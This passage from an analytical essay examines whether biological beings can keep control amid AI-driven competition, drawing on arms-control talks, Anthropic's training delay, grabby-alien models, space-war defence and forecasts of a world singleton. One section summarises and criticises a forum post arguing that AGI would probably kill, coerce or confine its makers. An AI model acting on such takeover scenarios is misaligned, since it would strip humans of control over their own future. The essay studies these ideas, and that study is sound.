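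On 20 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a wider understanding between Donald Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Unless they add further rules, both sides could keep the promise without leaving anyone in control, because an officer who approves every target without reviewing it is still "involved".

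The two governments have also created a way to discuss violations. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their September announcements, which set up regular talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel can keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't show whether the other is telling the truth.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, have produced less. The 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports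 that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The cooperation condition roughly predicts this difference. Governments rarely, if ever, have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and they gain little by leaving that decision to a machine unless they fear losing their forces within minutes. A drone that has to wait for an operator can lose every fight with one that doesn't, and it stops working if the enemy jams its radio link. But two leaders can also agree on a sentence more easily than 128 governments can agree on a treaty, so the difference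 may have little to do with what governments gain by leaving decisions to machines.

Other arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House still sees some promise in agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology and an agreement made now would not be out of date within months. This is reassuring only while people run those armed forces, since automated ones might adopt new technology as fast as they could build it.

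### Restraint by one company

A single competitor can also hold back without an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next AI model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later models more capable.

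StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead could use it for two such delays before its rivals caught up, but biological control would impose delays for as long as it lasted.

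The delay may also have gained less than six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause in AI research, used the group's model to estimate the effects of Amodei's measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research, and delaying one step of a project delays the whole project very little when work on the other steps continues.

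| Measure | Estimated median delay, according to Lifland |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

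The estimates assume that developers observe the waiting periods for as long as progress is rapid. These estimates are uncertain, but a short wait repeated with every model could plausibly have more effect than a single longer one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) does not want Anthropic to stop alone. He calls a halt in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require the longer waiting period of every leading US developer. He also argues that good practices can spread without a law, because when recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it. If so, restraint helps a company recruit, which makes defecting less tempting. But this works only while companies need people whose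 opinions they have to respect, and full automation would remove most of that need.

Lifland doubts that restraint within one country would be enough. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. Even the six-week delay was hard for outsiders to verify. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one group of models and would have waited anyway. Another replied that if the company was lying, an employee would probably expose it. Employees who report violations are among the best means of enforcing a treaty today, but an automated laboratory would have very few employees.

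### When an agreement is itself a singleton

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to cover permanent alliances and some self-enforcing moral codes. Suppose a treaty kept biological beings in charge of several independent civilizations for a million years. Someone who claims that only a singleton could do this could say that the treaty had turned its members into one. Successful and failed agreements would then both confirm the claim, which is the same fault that Drago found in Mechanize's thesis. The part of the claim that concerns agreements would be true by definition and would not show whether independent powers could make a lasting agreement.

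Assadi treats world government and strong coordination as separate possibilities but admits that the boundary between them may be unclear. He uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force. He isn't sure whether, by that definition, the United States was one state or many from 1781 to 1789, when the Articles of Confederation joined the former colonies under a weak central government. A worldwide confederation of the same kind, formed by consent, would be equally hard to classify.

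A narrower version of the claim avoids this problem by covering only powers that could overtake or conquer one another. On this version, biological control can last among such powers only if a central authority has enough force to stop any of them from abandoning it, and none of them can leave. That authority could be a world republic, a dictatorship, or a machine that enforced the rule on everyone. A treaty among armed states would not qualify, however well it worked, and neither would a moral code or shared values.

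A counterexample would be a group of powers that kept their own armed forces and the right to leave, but maintained biological control for much longer than ln(*M*)/*a*, even though abandoning it would have been a real advantage. No such group exists yet, so for now we can only look at how well independent powers have kept other costly rules. The fishers of Alanya lived under the Turkish state, which could have stopped anyone from taking over the fishery by force. The agreement on CFCs involved no central authority, but countries had too little to gain from cheating for it to test the narrower claim. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the claim, since it continued for years under a treaty that nobody could enforce.

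The best evidence against the narrower claim may be that nuclear-armed states have not attacked each other with nuclear weapons since 1945, even though no central authority prevented them and a strike that destroyed all the victim's weapons could have been decisive. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, and the victim can retaliate before it loses its forces or soon afterwards, so the response comes within the time limit. But eighty years is a short test, and there have been several close calls. A missile launch is also much easier to see than a change in who makes a government's decisions, which may leave no trace outside the government's computers.

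## Whether defence or distance could protect a biologically governed society

Nuclear-armed states rely on retaliation more than on each other's promises. A society that could defeat any invasion would need those promises even less. It could keep slow biological beings in charge whether or not its neighbours did the same.

### How strong the defence would have to be

In the prisoner's dilemma, a civilization that keeps biological control while its neighbour abandons it gets *S*, the worst payoff, largely because the neighbour may grow strong enough to conquer it. If conquest is impossible, the civilization loses only some growth. As long as it values biological control more than that growth, it should keep control whatever its neighbours do, without needing a treaty or inspectors. Assadi therefore treats a strong defensive advantage, which makes territory much easier to hold than to take,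 as a way to avoid the coordination problem rather than solve it.

Suppose an attacker needs *D* times the defender's resources to win. In the growth model, rivals that start at the same size as a slower-growing society end up *G*^*c* times its size, where *c* is the control cost and *G* is the factor by which the rivals can grow before growth ends. The society is permanently safe if *D* is larger than *G*^*c*. With *G* at 10^20, a control cost of 10% requires a *D* above 100, which would be hard for any defence to achieve. A cost of 1% requires only about 1.6, and a cost of 0.1% about 1.05. A society that keeps its control cost low therefore needs only a small defensive advantage from geography or technology.

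Ten equal rivals attacking together would raise each of these thresholds tenfold. *D* can also fall when somebody invents a new weapon. If *D* is 3 and the control cost is 10%, a single rival reaches the necessary size after about 220 years at 5% growth, or 11 years at 100%.

A society that nobody can conquer may still lose every unclaimed star system to faster settlers. Strong defence makes that loss permanent, because the settlers can hold what they have taken as easily as the slow society can hold its home. So a defensive advantage could let biological control last forever in a small territory, while making an early lead in settling the rest more valuable.

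### The Andamanese and Tokugawa Japan

Assadi's historical example is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on a chain of islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers took over most of the world's good land but could not compete for islands they could not reach, so the sea protected the Andamanese as a strong defence would have.

This protection lasted long after ships could reach the islands. Arab travellers described them in the ninth century, about a thousand years before Britain founded a lasting colony there in 1858. In between, settlers probably stayed away because the islanders attacked strangers and had nothing valuable to trade. After 1858, disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese, one group of islanders, from several thousand people to a few dozen.

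The Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island still drive visitors away with arrows, but they could not stop the Indian navy. They keep their way of life because India forbids outsiders to approach, and a later government could change that rule. Biological beings might survive on similar terms inside an automated civilization, governing themselves only for as long as the machines around them allowed it.

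Japan was a much larger society that restricted a useful weapon under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought guns in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers in their civil wars. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) described how the Japanese then went back to the sword, and the story became a popular example of a people rejecting a powerful technology.

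Historians now think he exaggerated. The shoguns controlled who could make and own guns, but the regional lords kept guns in their arsenals and samurai went on studying gunnery. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were also common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and other animals. Japan mostly stopped improving its guns. Around 1850 its gunsmiths were still making matchlocks, a design that European armies had dropped about 150 years earlier.

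Three conditions made this possible. The first was internal unity. After the Tokugawa defeated the last of their rivals in 1615, a lord gained little by buying better guns and risked punishment if he seemed to be preparing for war. About 260 lords still had their own soldiers, so the shogun's monopoly of force was incomplete, but it was enough to prevent another civil war for two and a half centuries.

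Isolation probably mattered less, because it came after the peace had begun. In the 1630s the shoguns forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and restricted European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki, though trade with China and Korea continued. This kept foreign weapons and allies away from ambitious lords.

The third condition, which Japan did not control, was the lack of a strong enemy nearby. Unity and limits on foreign contact did not protect Korea, which had strong enemies nearby. Japan invaded it twice in the 1590s, and the Manchus invaded it twice in the 1620s and 1630s. No foreign power attempted a full invasion of Tokugawa Japan.

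That changed when steamships and industrial weapons brought distant powers within reach. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with four American warships and demanded a treaty, and the shogun's government signed one the next year. The Dutch had warned the government about a year before Perry arrived, but that was too little time to build a modern navy. The shogunate fell in 1868. The new government imported foreign weapons and factories as fast as it could, and Japan remained independent.

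Japan thus avoided conquest by abandoning the practices that had made it weak. A biologically governed society could likewise save itself from an automated rival by automating, but it would lose the biological control it had been trying to protect. Japan's case supports the claim that restraint needs a strong central authority, but it also shows how little such an authority can do about rivals outside its borders.

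### How long until civilizations meet

A government of the whole Earth could, like the shogun, come to face outside rivals. Once independent colonies or aliens came within reach, it would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and competition would resume. How long that takes depends on how far away they are.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated this from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If evolution has to complete *n* very unlikely steps before a technological species appears, the chance that a planet completes them all by time *t* rises in proportion to *t*^*n*. When *n* is 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most stars outlast the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should appear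 long after ours.

Their answer is that there is a deadline. Some civilizations expand and fill the universe, and a species like ours can arise only in places they have not yet reached. They call these civilizations "grabby" and assume that each one:

- expands in every direction, at a speed common to all of them;
- visibly changes the space it controls;
- arises at random, with a probability that grows as a power of time, but never inside another's territory;
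- lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

The model has three unknowns. We can roughly estimate the power from Earth's history. We can estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations appear from our own date, if we assume it is a typical date for one to begin. We can estimate their expansion speed from the fact that we don't see any. Slow expanders would appear as enormous altered patches in the sky, but those moving at nearly the speed of light would reach most places soon after their light does, so few observers would see them before they arrived. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our empty sky poorly.

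Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years, though the waiting times in two of the scenarios vary widely.

| Scenario | 1% of waits are shorter than | 25% are shorter than | 75% are shorter than |
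|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| *n* = 12, three quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

This argument depends on humanity being early. If planets around small, long-lived stars are almost never habitable, its early appearance is less puzzling, and the main reason to believe in the deadline is weaker. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would require advanced life to follow a path much like Earth's.

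If they are roughly right, slow decisions would do little harm in the competition with aliens. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates that delaying expansion by a year would lose about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach, assuming nobody else wants it. A two-year delay for debate before the first ships left would double that loss.

A permanently lower speed matters more, though far less than it did in the race between two civilizations ten light years apart, where no one else blocked the faster side. Grabby civilizations have neighbours in every direction, so they soon run out of room to expand. If they all started expanding at the same time from a regular cubic grid, one that moved 2% slower than the others would end up with about 5% less space than they did. One that moved 10% slower would end up with about 23% less.

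A civilization's own colonies could become rivals much sooner, since they may stop obeying it. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) shows that the most distant colonies might never be able to send a message back.

### Whether war between the stars would favour defence

Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens after two grabby civilizations meet. They might fight, or they might settle on a border.

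In a talk recorded in March 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that a border is more likely. He presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each galaxy is controlled by one civilization that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

Lasers arrive without warning, but from another galaxy they are hard to aim at a target that can change course. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so an attacker there sees targets in the Milky Way as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Planets and stars are easy to predict over that time, but a habitat with engines that changes its speed by just 10 metres a second will end up roughly a sixth of a light year from where the attacker expected it.

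Projectiles moving at nearly the speed of light can correct their aim on the way, but at 90% of the speed of light, the light from their launch arrives more than 250,000 years before they do. The defender can then use a laser to push them slightly off course, so that they miss their target and fly into empty space. This takes far less energy than launching them did, and the defender doesn't have to destroy them. Invasion fleets have to brake, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years before they arrived. They would then have to fight an enemy with all its industry nearby.

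Wiblin concludes that an attacker would use more resources than it could gain, so whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. The argument assumes known physics, a prepared defender and two sides of similar strength. An anonymous online review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes several of the steps. For instance, Millidge suggests sheltering habitats behind a black hole, but the review notes that the black hole's gravity would bend an attacker's beam around it and focus the light. The review accepts that the main conclusion may still be right.

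The conclusion is weaker for neighbouring stars, where a young civilization would first meet its rivals. At ten light years, an attacker's information is 20 years old when the beam lands. The habitat that changed its speed by 10 metres a second has moved only about 6 million kilometres from its expected position. That is still enough to dodge a narrow beam, but the attacker has much less space to search. Warning times are also shorter. A projectile launched from ten light years away at 90% of the speed of light arrives about 13 months after the light from its launch, and at 99% the gap is about 37 days. Both are too short for an assembly that debates for two years. If the first light the defenders detect left the projectile when it was one light-hour away, they have less than seven minutes at the lower speed.

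Biological rulers would therefore have to let machines defend them under standing rules. They would lose little control by doing so, since shooting down a projectile does not commit the civilization to new goals. Retaliation is harder to automate safely, because a false alarm could start a war lasting millennia.

Wiblin's ideal defender also scatters its population among billions of moving habitats. The members of an assembly could scatter too, but two members a light year apart would wait two years for the answer to a question. They could decide faster if they travelled together in one habitat, but then a single hit could kill them all. Machines face the same trade-off between safety and speed, though they can leave copies of themselves in many places and lose little when one is destroyed.

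A species that still lives on one planet has none of these defences. Wiblin acknowledges that anyone with a powerful enough laser could predict Earth's position and destroy it. He takes Earth's survival as evidence that no hostile civilization with such a laser is nearby.

In the very long run, distance may become a perfect defence. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, and eventually even light will be unable to cross from one group to the next. Assadi says this will take tens of billions of years, but he cites Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), which puts it at around 150 billion. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) gives estimates of 100 and 120 billion. All of these figures assume that the acceleration continues, which is the standard view in cosmology but is not settled.

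Isolation would come far too late to prevent the meetings that Hanson and colleagues predict within about two billion years. A slow society would have to hold its territory by other means for at least 50 times as long. Isolation also would not separate neighbours within a group of galaxies. Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies, and rivals among them could keep competing for as long as they had energy.

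### Many civilizations, little territory

Defence and distance might thus keep biological beings in charge, but of little. This affects what the postbiological hypothesis would mean if true, because Dick's figure of one in a million was a share of civilizations and doesn't measure how much each one holds.

Hanson and colleagues call civilizations quiet if they expand slowly, die early or leave no visible mark. Suppose there are 1,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one, all under biological control and each with a single star. If the grabby one is automated and holds a million average galaxies of 100 million stars each, 99.9% of civilizations are biologically governed, but they hold only one star in every hundred billion. Whether this universe counts as biological or postbiological depends on whether one counts civilizations or stars.

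The contrast depends on the quiet civilisations staying very small. If each of the 1,000 governed a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, together they would hold half of all the stars. The contrast also depends on them surviving the arrival of the grabby civilisation, either because it could not conquer them or because it chose not to, as India has with the Sentinelese.

A quiet civilization also isn't necessarily governed by biological beings. An automated civilization may not want to expand, and a biological assembly that sets only the major goals may send out machines that settle galaxies almost as fast as any other civilization's.

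### What an empty sky can show

Nobody has found any sign of other civilizations, even though the galaxy is old enough for probes to have spread throughout it. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the whole galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. The galaxy is thousands of times older than that.

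*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 forum post, argues from the Fermi paradox that biological beings do not stay in charge. It holds that either humanity is the first civilization or something regularly stops civilizations from leaving large traces in space. On its account, large-scale settlement needs enormous computing power, and a society with that much will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any work people can, before it settles the galaxy. Biological beings are unlikely to all agree to stay small for millions of years, so AGI probably stops them from expanding by killing them, persuading them or, most plausibly, forcing them to stay small. The post concludes that futures in which AGI helps people pursue their own ambitions are unlikely to last, since otherwise "the sky would look different."

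The weakest step is the assumption that either we are first or something stops civilizations from expanding. In the model of grabby civilizations, neither is true. Others started before us and control almost half the universe, and nothing stops them, but we don't see them because they travel almost as fast as their light. The post treats being first as an unlikely coincidence, but if "first" means first in our part of the universe, the model implies that any new civilization should expect to be first, because it could not have arisen in a region that others had already taken.

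A second problem is that AI domination would not by itself explain why we see no alien civilizations. A commenter on the post pointed out that we see no AI civilizations either, so whether AI rules over biological beings is a separate question. Another comment defended the argument on the grounds that, without AI domination, we would have to explain why both the biological beings and their machines stayed small, whereas a single dominant AI could have stable preferences and enforce them on everyone.

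That works for one civilization but not for many. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations within our view had each come under a dominant AI, and that each AI had a 99% chance of preferring to stay small. The chance that all of them did would be about 0.004%. The argument works only if almost all dominant AIs want the same thing. If civilizations are very rare, their rarity could explain the silence without such agreement. The Earth scientist Craig Walton, in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, prefers this explanation. He finds it contrived that AI would be aggressive enough to destroy its makers and then never expand. A commenter suggested that settling space may be too hard, perhaps even for machines, which would explain the silence without assuming that anyone dominates.

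We may also have failed to detect civilizations that exist. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that civilizations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could have expanded in ways that are hard to see. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) treats the whole paradox as a question about our ability to detect other civilizations.

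Small biological civilizations would be even harder to find. By Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that another quiet one had ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million to one, assuming each lasts a million years. Even then, we would probably have missed it, because searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's stars.

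If the post were right, it would support only part of the case for a singleton, because the singleton would be an AI that its biological subjects could not overrule. The sky could also look empty if the biological beings were in charge and had chosen not to expand into space.

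## How likely a singleton is to form

If biological beings need a singleton to stay in charge, their prospects depend on whether one will form. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He calls this an open question and gives no date, but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not".

Part of his case is that people have organized themselves on an ever larger scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also into regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. Assadi sees a similar trend in the history of life, from single cells to complex organisms to ant colonies and wolf packs. But he also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

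Both descriptions of the past are accurate, but they suggest opposite forecasts. To choose between the forecasts, we need to know what caused states to grow and whether the same causes could produce the final merger. In *Long-Term Trends in World Politics*, Modelski (2005) similarly distinguishes trends, which we can describe and perhaps extrapolate, from processes, which we can explain.

### Extrapolating the number of states

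In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 it had 193. If the number kept falling at that average rate, it would halve about every 310 years and reach one around the year 4350. Carneiro called the trend irresistible but thought a world state would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to form.

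Other researchers have fitted curves to longer or more detailed records. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) uses 289 archaeological traditions from the past 12,000 years. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) uses an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's area or population. For example, three states with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% have an effective number of about 2.2.

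| Source | Measure | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration, fitted with a quadratic curve | By 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number by area, falling exponentially | About 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number by population, falling exponentially | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Both, combined with the size of the largest state | By 4600 |

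A long trend like this is not a guarantee. Taagepera and Nemčok themselves warn that projections are not predictions, and that the number and size of states have often changed completely within a single century. The projection also depends heavily on the starting date. Membership of the United Nations has risen from 51 in 1945 to 193, mostly because colonies became independent, so anyone who extrapolated from 1945 would expect more states. The exponential curve also has to fail eventually, because soon after it reaches one state it implies less than one.

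Carneiro's explanation of the trend gives a better reason for doubt. He compared the Amazon forest with the river valleys of coastal Peru. Villages fought each other in both places, but in the Amazon the losers could move away and clear new land. The Peruvian valleys had desert on both sides, so the losers had to stay and submit to the winners. Villages there merged into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into states.

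By this reasoning, unification is more likely while everyone is confined to one planet. Once people or machines can settle other stars, the losers of a conflict can again move away, as they did in the Amazon. Two powers that share the whole world would also lack one reason to merge that chiefdoms had, because they have no outside enemy. A chiefdom that absorbed its neighbour became stronger against the next chiefdom.

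### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, offers a mechanism as well as a trend. He argues that people want recognition as much as they want safety. By recognition he means that others accept them as independent subjects with rights. Groups want it too, and those who are denied it will fight for it. Meanwhile, competition between states makes weapons more destructive, so these fights become more and more expensive. Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages:

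1. States treat each other as enemies and may conquer each other.
2. They accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle their disputes without war.
4. They defend each other against any aggressor.
5. A world state enforces the rules that states had until then followed voluntarily.

The world can return to an earlier stage at any point, but Wendt thinks every stage before a world state is unstable. Even a successful world conqueror would face revolts until it treated its subjects as equals. He admits that the step from collective security to a world state is the hardest to explain, because the great powers would have to give up the most. He argues that smaller states will acquire more dangerous weapons and join forces, until the great powers are safer under a common law than outside it. He guesses that a world state will emerge in 100 to 200 years, though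 his argument doesn't depend on the date.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's theory of an inevitable world state relies on human choice but also neglects it, since people who can choose can choose to keep their states. The theory is also hard to test, because Wendt counts any setback as temporary and sets no deadline.

Automation could weaken the pressures that Wendt expects to lead to a world state. In his account, states give up limited wars partly because their citizens don't want to die in them, and citizens would have less reason to object if machines did the fighting. A government that no longer needed its people's work or loyalty could also deny them recognition more easily. But automated weapons might be so destructive that governments would want a common authority sooner.

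### Unification by consent

Governments might transfer power to a world body gradually and without war. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and that Hanson expects national elites to merge into one global elite, which might eventually become a kind of world government. A movement that does not exist yet could also drive the change. Someone asking in the year 600 whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. That example was not peaceful, however, because the caliphate expanded largely by conquest.

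In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) expect that if some form of world governance comes at all, it will come within a few centuries. They cite the growth of international institutions and trade. Trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but nearly all of that rise came before 2008. Their "world system of governance" also includes a union of states like the European Union, whose members keep their own armies and may leave, as Britain did in 2020. Such a union would be a successful agreement, but not a central authority that could stop a member from automating its government.

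Fear might persuade governments to go further. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars, and that another catastrophe could speed up unification. But the Second World War and the atomic bomb did not produce a world state. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Scholars became interested in world government again in the 2000s, as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reported that almost nobody in the academic debates wanted a centralized, coercive world government.

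Loyalty to smaller groups is one obstacle to a singleton. Marks, who studied the largest polities in western European history, argues that large-scale government brings benefits such as trade and protection, but that people's attachment to their own communities limits how far it can extend. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whose objections Jebari and Adler discuss, holds that states will not submit to institutions that are tools of their rivals.

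Bostrom's route to a singleton through shared values would avoid this obstacle only if every advanced culture came to want the same outcomes and did not care who ruled. Two governments that both want to rule the same province share a goal, and they may fight over the province for that reason.

### Conquest after uneven growth

A power that grew much faster than all others might be able to form a singleton without their consent. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from about 15%, roughly the current share of China or the United States, to 95%.

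Growing from 15% to 95% of world output would be a much larger jump than Britain's. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about three quarters of world output. To reach 95%, its output would have to grow about 108-fold relative to the rest.

Whether it could do this depends on how long it grows faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts with a 15% share and its growth speeds up while everyone else continues to grow at 3% a year. The shares stop changing once the others reach the same growth rate.

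| Head start | Final share if fast growth is 10% a year | 100% a year | 1,000% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15% | 22% | 96% |
| 2 years | 17% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 years | 20% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Near-simultaneous growth therefore prevents conquest unless growth is extraordinarily fast. Amodei says the US lead over China in AI is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If that became an equal lead in economic growth, the leading country would end up with 22% to 32% of world output at the middle rate. At 1,000% a year, when output doubles about every 25 days, a six-month lead would be enough for conquest. Assadi adds that a leader could also pull ahead at ordinary growth rates if its rivals stagnated, but this would take much longer.

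Economic size alone doesn't decide who wins a war. If an attacker needs *D* times the defender's resources to win, it needs *D*/(1 + *D*) of the world's resources to defeat everyone else combined. That is 75% if *D* is 3 and 95% if *D* is 19. Nuclear weapons can make *D* very large. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

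Technology could also change *D* without any change in wealth. If only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world with the economy it already had. If everyone could block them, the country with the best conventional forces might be able to do the same. Mearsheimer doubts that any state could conquer the world, because oceans make it hard to use force far from home. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have already made distance less of an obstacle.

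### Whether AI would give one power a decisive lead

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Even an advantage that large may not produce a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb.

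Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether a singleton could form through economic growth. Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But if AI can do all the work, output can buy more AI workers, which produce more output, so larger economies may grow at a faster rate. In Davidson's simple model, an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. Suppose one country produces 60 units and its rival 40. When the first reaches 600, the second has reached only 100, and the leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%. When the leader reaches 6,000, its rival has about 118, and the leader's share is 98%.

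Trade changes this result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and all other countries traded with each other but not with it, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output at the start, either alone or with its allies. Davidson estimates that an AI boom as uneven as the industrial revolution could take the United States to about 70%. He uses a smaller figure than Assadi's for Britain's rise, an eightfold increase in its share, but a larger starting share for the United States.

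Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build robots, and the new industry would grow abroad. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson concludes that one country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version of this is a group of allies that restricts authoritarian countries' access to AI.

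An alliance that outgrew the rest of the world would not yet be a singleton, because some of its members could then outgrow the others. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start. A single government faces less of this risk because it can stop its own provinces from breaking away. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though still "strikingly plausible".

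*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models the same contest between two economies. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI and how much hardware they own. A lead can widen itself because wide use produces data that improve the AI, and profits pay for more hardware. Copying and slow construction counteract this. In a simplified example, if a lead widens itself by 30% a year and copying narrows it by 20%, it grows by about 10% a year. If the two rates are reversed, it shrinks by about 10% a year.

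Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, early leads faded. In others, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without any AI improving itself. Followers had much more effect if they acted while they were only slightly behind. They could often delay or prevent dominance that came from investment and wide use, but could do little once self-improving AI was driving it. Sytsma assumes that the AI is reliable and stays under control, so the simulations can't show who would be in charge of the winner.

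Neither Davidson's argument nor Sytsma's model settles what would happen if rivals used force. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the forum version of Davidson's essay, thinks even a small nation could do so with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that other countries neither attack it nor impose a very strong trade embargo. In the commenter's view, once AI had replaced the human researchers, nobody could leak secrets and rivals could not place a human spy.

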